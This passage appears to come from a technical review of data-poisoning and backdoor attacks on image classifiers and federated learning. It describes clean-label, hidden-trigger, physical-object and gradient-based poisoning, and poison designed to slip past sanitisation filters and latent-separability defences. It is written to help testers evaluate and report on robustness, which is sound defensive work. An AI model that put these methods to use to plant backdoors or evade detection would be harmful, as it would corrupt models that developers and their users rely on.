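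An attacker can avoid false labels by adding the trigger to images that really belong to the target class, after making them harder for a model to classify. One of Turner and colleagues' methods does this with small pixel changes that confuse a separate model, although a person can still recognise the object. The trigger is then easier to learn than the image's normal features. With 75 such images, ASR passed 50% for half of the CIFAR-10 classes, and overall accuracy did not noticeably change.

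The attack's success depended on details of the training process. Many developers randomly crop and flip training images, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless but strengthened the attack when Turner and colleagues put the trigger in all four corners. They also trained models with a faint trigger and tested them with a bold version. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the bold one almost always succeeded. A tester who only uses the trigger as it appears in the training data can therefore underestimate the attack.

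**Hidden triggers.** In Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the labels are correct and the trigger doesn't appear in the training data at all. The attacker takes an image t from the target class and a marked image s from another class, then searches for a poisoned image z:

- minimise the distance between f(z) and f(s), where f gives a neural network's internal features
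- no pixel of z may differ from t by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255

The poisoned image z looks like t to a person, but its features inside the network resemble those of a marked image. Saha and colleagues added 100 such poisoned images to 800 ordinary target images and trained a classifier to tell two ImageNet classes apart. It classified 98.2% of clean images correctly but only 43.7% of marked images from the other class, while a clean model classified 98.7% of those marked images correctly. The researchers also tested spectral signatures, a defence that looks for unusual examples in a model's internal features. It found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten class pairs.

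This attack assumes that the developer retrains only the final layers of an existing network. In a separate comparison, the attack became weaker when Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, with accuracy on marked images rising from 50.4% to 64.6%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch, but that its own gradient-based version works on them. A developer who tested only the 2019 attack on a model trained from scratch could wrongly conclude that hidden triggers were not a threat.

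**Physical objects.** An attacker who can't edit an image between the camera and the model may still be able to trigger a backdoor by wearing an object. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, then poisoned a quarter of the training data for a face-recognition model. On one widely used network, sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, tape and temporary tattoos gave an ASR of 98% to 100%. Earrings gave an ASR of only 69% and lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 92%, because the network relied more on the middle of the face than on its edges.

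Testers may not need to take thousands of photographs, because Wenger and colleagues found that a model trained on digitally added objects also responded to people wearing the real ones. Testers can also use objects already in the dataset. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans next to guitars or motorcycles, and relabelled those images. With 20% poison, triggers from the Open Images dataset had an average ASR of 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. The search excluded hands, eyes and other common human features because they would set off the backdoor by accident, so false activation is important to measure for this kind of trigger.

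Some image features act as triggers even when nobody has poisoned the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". It also cites an earlier finding that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards predicting "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in publicly available models, including an unpoisoned image classifier whose predictions change when a small patch is added. A pattern that reliably changes a model's predictions is therefore not proof that someone tampered with the data.

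### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one input out of a million, and a developer tests the model on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 - (1 - 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

The developer would need about three million test inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Even then, one extra error among 10,000 answers would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would investigate. If the attacker invented the trigger, such as an odd pattern of pixels, it may never occur naturally, in which case a larger test set wouldn't help.

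The test set can also be poisoned, because developers often gather one large dataset and set part of it aside for testing. If the attacker poisoned the data before the split, some test images will contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. The test then counts the backdoored model's wrong answers on those images as correct, and it would count a clean model's right answers as errors.

### What ASR cannot show about the shipped model

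In a simulated attack, the tester knows the trigger and can put it on every test image to measure the attack success rate (ASR). But the ASR applies only to that trigger. If a white square in one corner reaches an ASR of 99%, the training process readily learns white squares in that corner at that poisoning rate. The result doesn't show whether the model to be deployed responds to a different trigger that an attacker planted earlier.

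Suppose an attacker has already poisoned the developer's data so that a yellow sticker makes the model answer "speed limit". Neither the clean accuracy nor the ASR for the white square would reveal this backdoor, since none of the test images has a yellow sticker. The developer could also test the model that will ship on images with white squares. If the squares didn't change its answers, a backdoor triggered by that white square would be unlikely, but the model could still have the sticker backdoor.

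Trying more triggers helps only a little. A 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions in an MNIST image, or about 346,000 combinations. A computer could try all of them on a model this small, but the attacker could have used a larger patch, shades of grey, a faint change across the whole image, or a trigger that moves from one image to the next.

A search for an unknown trigger has to narrow these possibilities. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is no different from any other feature a model learns. Some defences assume that the trigger is a small change to the image. Khaddaj and colleagues broke that assumption by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats, which made the model more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to other pictures. Their own detection method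 assumes instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It worked against a range of standard attacks, but finding a strongest feature does not show that a dataset is poisoned, because unpoisoned datasets have one too.

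## Experiments with gradient-based poisoning

Saha and colleagues calculated the pixel changes for their hidden triggers against a network whose internal features stayed fixed. In a gradient-based attack on a whole model, the attacker also has to account for how training on the poison changes those features.

### The two-level problem

The attacker looks for the set of poisoned examples, P, that does the most damage:

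- Choose P to maximise L(w), the loss on clean validation data of a model with parameters w.
- w must be the parameters that the victim's training produces from the clean data plus P.
- P must stay within the budget and within any limits on single examples, such as how far a pixel may change.

An attacker who wants one specific failure uses a different L, such as how strongly the model favours a wrong answer for one chosen image.

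Gradient-based poisoning has the same nested structure as optimised label flipping, but pixel brightness is continuous, so the attacker can follow a gradient instead of searching through combinations of flipped labels.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the model is just the average of 100 numbers. Ninety-five are clean and average zero. The attacker chooses the other five, p1 to p5, each between −10 and 10, to make the overall average as high as possible.

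average = (0 + p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5) / 100

Raising any poison point by 1 raises the average by 0.01. This gradient is the same here wherever the point lies, so the best attack puts all five points at the limit of 10, which shifts the average by 50/100 = 0.5.

The attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction in which to shift the average. Five points placed at random within the limit would produce no shift on average, because positive and negative values tend to cancel. The budget determines how many poison points the attacker can add. With ten poison points and 90 clean ones that still average zero, the shift doubles to 1.0. The constraint determines how far each point can go, so with five points, a filter that rejects everything beyond 5 halves the shift to 0.25. Without any constraint, a single point could move the average as far as the attacker liked.

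In a real model, the gradient changes as the poisoned data is modified, so the attacker has to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The search can also stop at a set of poisoned data that no small change would improve, even when a much better set exists.

### Getting the gradient through training

The validation data doesn't contain the poison. If the attacker moves a poison point p and holds the model fixed, L doesn't change at all, and the gradient is zero. The poison matters only because the victim trains on it, so the calculation has two factors:

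dL/dp = (dL/dw) × (dw/dp)

The first factor is how the damage changes with the model's parameters, which is routine to compute. The second is how the trained parameters change with the poison. This is 1/100 for the average, but nobody has a formula like that for a neural network.

Implicit differentiation gets the second factor from the fact that training ends where the training loss is flat. The average is the w that minimises ½Σ(w − x)², and the slope of that loss is 100w − Σx. Moving one poison point up by 1 changes the slope by −1, and w has to rise by 1/100 to bring it back to zero. With many parameters, the same argument gives

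dw/dp = −H⁻¹M

where H contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters (100 in the example), and M describes how the slope changes when the poison moves (−1 in the example). The attacker needs the training data, or similar data, and the victim's loss function. The attacker also has to train the model almost exactly to the minimum, which is practical for an SVM but rarely for a neural network. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that the time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory with the square. For a network with 450,000 parameters, H has about 200 billion entries. An iterative method called conjugate gradient avoids building H but still needs near-exact training.

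Influence functions use the same matrix to estimate what adding or altering an example would do, without retraining. They require the same knowledge, and because they assume the effect is linear, they are accurate only for small changes. With the 95 clean points, an influence function predicts that adding five points at 10 would shift the average by 50/95, or 0.53, but the true shift is 0.50. Koh and Liang's 2017 work on influence functions included an attack on a neural network. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, that attack kept the network's internal features fixed and poisoned only a simple classifier on top of them.

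Unrolling treats training as a chain of small updates and works backwards through them. Suppose training starts at zero and each update closes half the remaining gap to the average. Moving a poison point by 1 then changes w by 0.005 after one update and by 0.0075 after two, and the change approaches 0.01 with further updates. Stopping early gives the right direction here but underestimates the size of the change. The attacker needs suitable data and knowledge of the training procedure, and computing time grows with the number of updates. Storing all the intermediate versions of a large network would take too much memory, so the back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and colleagues recomputes them by running the training in reverse.

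Gradient matching doesn't differentiate through training at all. The attacker takes one trained model, holds it fixed and calculates two directions. The first, g_target, is the direction in which the parameters would move if the victim trained on the target image with the wrong label. The second, g_poison, is the direction in which they move when the victim trains on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

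1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions are identical. Training on the poison then also teaches the model the wrong answer for the target. The attacker needs the model's design, one trained copy and the images to be altered, but not the rest of the training set. The weakness is that the directions match at one point in training, and the attacker has to hope that they stay roughly aligned at the others.

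### Lowering overall accuracy

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used implicit differentiation to attack SVMs trained on 100 images each to distinguish two MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1. The attack copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then changed the pixels step by step to increase the error on 500 validation images. In the paper's example runs, one such image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the false label did alone. The pixel changes straightened the bottom of a 7, making it look more like a 1.

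These illustrative runs used a tiny training set, and the results varied a lot when the researchers repeated the experiment with new samples. As with the average, the damage to an SVM with a straight boundary could keep growing as the poison point moved away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the point could move.

Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and to models with more than two classes. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images and logistic regression, adding less than 6% poison almost doubled the error rate. They could also choose which mistake the model made. Adding less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%,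 mostly because the model classified them as 3s, while the error on other digits hardly rose.

The attack did much less damage to a convolutional neural network, the standard design for images at the time. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised its error only slightly, while the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they poisoned less than 1% of the data and tested only three of the ten digits.

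Later experiments used the full datasets. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) reran older attacks and added their own, TGDA, which combines implicit differentiation with a second neural network that generates all the poison at once. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) then introduced Gradient Canceling in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. This attack first damages a copy of the model by changing its parameters directly. It then looks for poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the damaged parameters, so that training settles there.

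The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed and, in brackets, how many hours the poison took to compute. The amount of poison was 3% of the clean training set in every case.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient Canceling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) | about 23 |
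| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 (162) | 13.73 |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for about three months and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, partly because the dataset was large. When Lu, Kamath and Yu kept the poison at 3% and added more training images, both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 SVM attack became weaker. ALFA's label flips could also weaken as the dataset grows.

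The Gradient Canceling figures for MNIST come from poison that includes pixel values outside the range of the clean images, and an ordinary image file can't store such values. Clipping the poison to that range reduced the losses to 11.28, 3.25 and 5.87 points. As with the average, a tighter limit on each poison point removed roughly half the damage. The clipped attack still did more than twice as much damage as TGDA on all three models.

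Lu and colleagues also worked out how much poison an attacker needs to reach a given set of damaged parameters. For logistic regression with two classes, suppose the clean data pulls the model away from the damaged parameters with strength c, measured along the direction of the parameters themselves. However extreme a poisoned example is, it can pull back in that direction with a strength of at most about 0.28. If the number of poisoned examples is ε times the number of clean ones, cancelling the pull requires

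0.28 × ε ≥ c, or ε ≥ 3.6c

With c = 0.14, the attacker needs half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such minimum if the poison can be arbitrarily extreme, because one example can then shift the fitted model by any amount, just as one point can shift an average.

The minimum applies only to one exact set of parameters, so a developer can't assume that a smaller amount of poison is safe. For the MNIST convolutional network, Lu and colleagues chose target parameters that lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, and estimated that reaching them would take almost as much poison as clean data. When they used a tenth as much poison as clean data, their attack did not reach those parameters but still lowered accuracy by 20.10 points.

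### Changing the answer for one image

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used gradient matching to make a model misclassify one chosen image, for example by labelling an otter as a dog. The victim trains a new network from scratch, and the attacker knows its design but not its random starting values or the order of the training images. The attack changes the poisoned images only slightly and keeps their correct labels.

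In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could alter 1% of the training images by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Geiping and colleagues tried ten targets and trained eight new victim models on the poisoned data for each. The attack succeeded every time when the victim trained without changing the images. When the victim randomly shifted and flipped the images during training, success fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% once the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poison, so these changes had looked like a fairly good defence only because the first attack ignored them.

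Gradient matching also took little enough computation to use on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. It took less than four hours, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that unrolls training through an ensemble of 24 models, would have needed over 500 days on one of their graphics processors. Altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels changed a ResNet-18's answer for the target in 80% of cases.

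The attack has to change only one answer, so a tester needs to check each chosen target directly. The success rate applies only to the kind of target tested.

### Poison prepared on a surrogate

When an attacker or tester prepares poison on a surrogate model, how much of its effect carries over to the victim's model depends on how similar the two models are.

In the spam and malware experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues, poisoned data made for one of the two linear classifiers did about as much damage to the other. It damaged the neural network less, but still noticeably. Poisoned data made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. In the digit classification experiments, poisoned data made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and data made for the convolutional network did no more damage to logistic regression than random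 label flips.

Geiping and colleagues measured how much less often attacks succeed when the poison is made on one image network and used against another. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and set a stricter limit on pixel changes, 8 brightness levels. The table gives the share of 100 attacks that succeeded.

| Poison prepared on | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
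| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Six models, two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding VGG11 models to the set of surrogates raised the attack's success against VGG11 from 8% to 35%. A tester who used a single surrogate would have found VGG11 almost immune, mostly because of the choice of surrogate. Crafting poison on several model designs takes more compute but is a sensible precaution if the tester can't attack the real model directly.

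They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design to the customer. The trained model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and among its top five choices in all of them. The test used a single target and larger pixel changes than the other experiments, so it shows that transfer to an unknown model is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works.

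### Poison recomputed during training

All of these attackers prepare the poison once, before the victim starts training. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who could see the model's current parameters and insert new poison at every step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave their label-flipping attacker similar abilities.

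Earlier work had shown that in distributed training, fabricated updates can make a model useless. An attacker who can submit only data is more restricted. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of most networks, so many fabricated updates don't correspond to any image. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated a harmful update, then searched for valid images and labels that would produce a similar one.

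With 1% poison in each batch, an attack modeled on an earlier one called Little is Enough made three of four training runs on a small convolutional network collapse. Little is Enough shifts the average honest update by an amount within the normal variation between examples. Two cruder attacks, designed to reverse the honest update or turn it at right angles, at most slowed training slightly with the same proportion of poison.

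The result depended heavily on the training algorithm. The collapses happened with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a common alternative that rescales each update, fabricated updates still destroyed the model at 1%, but poisoned images did not, even at 20%. The poisoned images delayed the best result from the fourth pass through the data to somewhere between the 17th and the 34th, and lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%. Using the version of the model saved at its best point in training also limited the damage.

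Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now. Their results, like El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack, matter mainly for systems that keep learning from outside contributions while outsiders can inspect the model.

### Using these attacks as a stress test

Gradient-based attacks make full use of a tester's white-box knowledge, so they can find weaknesses that random label flips miss. In the experiments on full datasets, label flipping lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.16 points, while Gradient Canceling lowered it by 13.73 points with the same amount of poison. A successful attack gives the tester a poisoned dataset and a damaged model, which prove that the weakness exists under those conditions.

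As with label flipping, a failed gradient-based attack does not prove that a model is safe. A tester who ran TGDA on ResNet-18 in 2022 would have measured a 5.54-point drop in accuracy from 3% poison. A year later, the figure for the same model and budget was more than twice as high. The gap can be even larger for attacks on single images. Geiping and colleagues replaced the gradient-matching objective in their own set-up with that of Poison Frogs, an older attack designed for models in which only the last layers are retrained. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the success rate fell from 90% to 1.25%.

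Before taking a failed attack as evidence that the model is robust, the tester should check that the attack works. It should succeed against a model already known to be vulnerable and beat random label flips at the same budget. Restarting the search from different random positions helps when it gets stuck, and Geiping and colleagues used eight restarts for each attack. The tester can also raise the budget until the attack succeeds. If it still fails when half the training data is poison, the cause is more likely to be a weak attack than a robust model.

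## What happens when attacks are rerun under different conditions

Poison Frogs almost always failed in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, but in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) it succeeded 92% of the time under conditions close to those it was designed for. The paper re-created four published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and then changed the conditions. Two of the attacks, feature collision (the method behind Poison Frogs) and convex polytope, are meant to change the classifier's answer for one chosen image. The other two are the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues.

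### How feature collision works

The attacker starts with a target image t, such as an aeroplane that the model should call a frog, and a base image b, which really is a frog. They then search for a poisoned image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives a network's internal features. The first term pulls the features of the poisoned image towards those of the aeroplane. The second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between the two. If the pixel changes are small, the label "frog" still looks correct to a person. A model that retrains on x learns that features like these mean "frog", so it calls the aeroplane a frog too.

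The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned images and only requires the target's features to be a weighted average of those images' features. The network's last layer is linear, so its scores for a weighted average of features are the same weighted average of the individual scores. If it classifies every poisoned image as a frog, it must also classify the target as a frog.

Both attacks depend on the feature extractor f. If the victim's network computes different features from the attacker's, the poisoned images may no longer be near the target in feature space.

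### Changing the conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured each attack success rate below over 100 trials, choosing the target, the classes and the base images at random.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
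| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same as baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's design unknown to attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (same as baseline) | 2% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

The paper's appendix gives 12% instead of 19% for convex polytope in the second row. The paper also gives two different pixel limits for the hidden-trigger baseline, so the cause of the drop to 59% is unclear.

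The second row is the closest to ordinary practice, since most developers of image classifiers use stochastic gradient descent and randomly crop and flip the training images. The baselines were less realistic. For feature collision, the victim first trained on clean CIFAR-10, then trained for 20 more passes on the same images with the poison added. To match this setup, a real attacker would have to add the poison after the training on clean images had finished.

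The size and image of the trigger patch also affected success rates. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8 × 8 patch but only 20% with a 3 × 3 patch. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the one from the hidden-trigger attack, shrunk to the same 3 × 3 size, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

Some of the original papers also used too few trials to give precise results. The hidden-trigger paper reported results for ten random class pairs on CIFAR-10. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 with 100.

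In most of these tests, the attacker didn't adapt to the new conditions, so the results don't show that the attacks are harmless in practice. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 1% with a trigger in one corner, but Turner and colleagues' four-corner version survives random cropping and flipping. Preparing the poison on several network designs instead of one also helped the attacker. With 250 poisoned images among 2,500, this raised feature collision's success rate against unknown designs from 17% to 69%.

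Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same rules, with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8 levels. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Witches' Brew averaged 26%. Its success rates matched Geiping and colleagues' own results against ResNet-18 and VGG11 but were lower against MobileNet-V2 (25%). On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded more often than Witches' Brew (44% against 32%), although it had succeeded only 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. A tester who uses only the attack that ranked first in someone else's benchmark may therefore miss the one that works best on their own model.

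### Why the same poisoning rate gives different results

In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set.

| Poisoned images / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
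| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope looks like by far the most dangerous attack with 500 training images, and the clean-label backdoor looks almost useless, but their order is reversed with 50,000 images.

The clean-label backdoor attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, and 68% of the time with 400 among 40,000. The poisoning rate was 1% in both cases, but the larger dataset contained twice as many poisoned images. This probably explains the difference, since a model must be trained on a certain number of examples of the trigger to learn it. Manoj and Blum's proof suggests that this number need not grow with the amount of clean data.

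More clean data can also make an attack on a single image harder, because the poison has to outweigh the correctly labelled images that resemble the target, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Convex polytope may gain little from extra poisoned images, because a few are already enough to surround the target. This is only a possible explanation, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. Under the common benchmark rules, convex polytope succeeded 19% of the time with 5 poisoned images, 33% with 25 and 4% with 500, with poison again held at 1% of the training data.

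A small pilot can therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect at full size. If a full-size run is too expensive, the tester can run the attack at several smaller sizes and vary the number and proportion of poisoned examples separately.

The tester also has to decide how much poison an attacker could realistically place. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the dataset.

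### Realistic budgets in federated learning

The choice of budget matters even more in federated learning, where a server combines updates from many devices in each training round. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, cite earlier work showing that label flipping in this setting works only if enough participants are malicious and they keep taking part.

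Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most research assumed far too many compromised devices. They looked at attacks meant to lower overall accuracy and replaced the usual assumptions with figures they considered realistic for services running on phones.

| Assumption | Earlier studies | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total devices | 50 to 100 | thousands to billions |
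| Devices chosen in each round | all | a small fraction |
| Devices with poisoned data | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% |
| Devices sending fabricated updates | 20% to 50% | at most 0.01% |

The last limit is lower because an attacker has to break into a device to fabricate its update, which is harder than poisoning its data. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the paper's price of about $25 a phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion, while buying enough to control 0.01% would cost about $2.5 million.

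Choosing only a few devices per round also limits the attacker. In the largest experiment, the server chose 50 of 34,000 simulated devices in each of 500 rounds. If 0.1% of the devices are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

or about 24 of the 500 rounds. With 0.01%, it is two or three rounds. With 25%, it is practically every round.

The next table shows the accuracy that remained when the server simply averaged the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records.

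| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Fabricated updates from 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives different accuracy losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from fabricated updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested norm-bounding, a simple defence in which the server shrinks any update larger than a set size. With norm-bounding, no attack in the realistic range reduced accuracy by more than about one point.

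Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice". The evidence for this is good when the attacker only poisons data or the server uses norm-bounding. It is much weaker for fabricated updates under plain averaging, where losses of 9 or 10 points are large for so few devices. The measure of damage also favours the defender. One fabricated update can stop the model from learning anything further, but they recorded the model's best accuracy in any round, including rounds before that update arrived. A developer who deployed the model from the final round could lose much more accuracy.

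The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% came from surveys and discussions among specialists, and nobody had counted compromised devices. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they knew how these services operate but also had a stake in the findings. The results don't cover backdoors, and Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a label-flipping attack that plants one despite state-of-the-art defences. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, provides a more recent comparison of attacks and defences.

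### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Tests that assume millions of compromised phones overstate the danger. A test can also understate it if the poison wasn't designed to evade the defence being tested.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied filters that delete suspicious training examples. They tried five, each of which removed the 5% of each class that scored worst on one measure:

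- distance from the average example of the class
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages
- loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add poison equal to 3% of the clean data and required the attack to succeed whichever filter the developer used. None of the existing attacks they tested met this requirement.

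Koh and colleagues' attacks place poisoned examples in tight groups. Each example then has close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter doesn't remove it. The model also tends to fit a group more closely than a single odd example, which lowers the loss of every example in the group. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping need not weaken the attack. If the developer trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression, and the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, the attacker can use copies of two distinct points, one per class, to achieve any result reachable with more distinct points. Adding a little random noise keeps the copies from being exact duplicates.

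Grouping doesn't get poison past the two filters based on class averages, because 3% poison barely moves an average. The attacker therefore works out those filters' cutoffs and searches only for poison that falls within them.

Two of the three attacks also use "decoy parameters". Like Gradient Canceling, they steer training towards a bad model chosen in advance, here one that still fits the clean data reasonably well. Since the attacker knows roughly which model the developer will end up with, they can choose poison with a low enough loss under that model to pass the loss filter.

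Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on an SVM trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron spam dataset, so 3% of the training set is about 124 emails. The clean model had a test error of 2.9%. The table gives the test error with whichever filter worked best.

| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence (follows the gradient, no decoy) | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT (cancels the clean data's gradient at the decoy) | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
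| Min-max (adds high-loss points that fit the decoy) | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

Without the decoy, the min-max attack raised the error to only 10.0%, because the loss filter caught much of the poison. A tester using that version would have measured about a third of the error that the full attack added, and would have credited the filter with preventing the rest. On IMDB film reviews, the full attack raised the error from 11.9% to 29.2%.

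The filters worked on some data. The influence attack hardly affected a model that distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 7, consistent with an earlier proof that two of the filters protect that dataset against small amounts of poison. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the developer used a different loss function or made only one pass through the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four did not. A person might also have noticed the poisoned emails, since their word counts need not correspond to any real sentence.

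Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more harmful when the defence was the filter based on distance from the class average, although developers might expect it to help because it limits how much any one example can affect the model. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean data and the poison.

Backdoor defences can fail for similar reasons. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in a model's internal features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that this assumption held for a diverse set of existing attacks, then designed new attacks that violate it. The new attacks include poisoned examples that weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, and they vary how the trigger appears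 in training so that it still works afterwards. Defences that relied on the assumption performed poorly against them.

Making poison harder to detect sometimes makes the attack much less effective. In Dey and Islam's experiments, the flipped labels that escaped the audit planted a much weaker backdoor. A tester therefore has to measure both how much poison gets through the defence and how much damage that poison does.

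The timing of an attack can also affect the result. Li and colleagues describe an "on-off" attack on federated systems that track each participant's reputation. The participant behaves honestly until the server trusts it, trains on flipped labels for a while, then behaves honestly again to recover its reputation. A test in which malicious participants attack from the first round would make a reputation system look better than it is.

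### What a test report has to state

A success rate belongs to an attack, a training process and a defence together. Anyone who wants to use the number for another model needs to know how far that model's situation differs, so the report has to state:

- what the attacker wanted, how the tester counted success, and how often a clean model gives the same answer
- what the attacker knew, including whether they had the test data, and what they could change
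- the poison count, the poisoning rate, what the rate is a share of, and the size of the training set
- the limits on each poisoned example and, for a backdoor, the trigger's pattern, size and position in training and in testing
- the model's design, whether it trained from scratch, and the optimiser, augmentation and regularisation
- which surrogate models the attacker used, if any
- the defence and its settings, how much clean data it removed, and whether the attacker designed the poison to get past it
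- how many trials the tester ran, how they chose the targets, how much the results varied, and which saved version of the model they measured
- for federated learning, the number of participants, how many the server chose in each round, and how it combined their updates
- where the assumed budget came from, such as a measurement, expert opinion or a deliberate worst case

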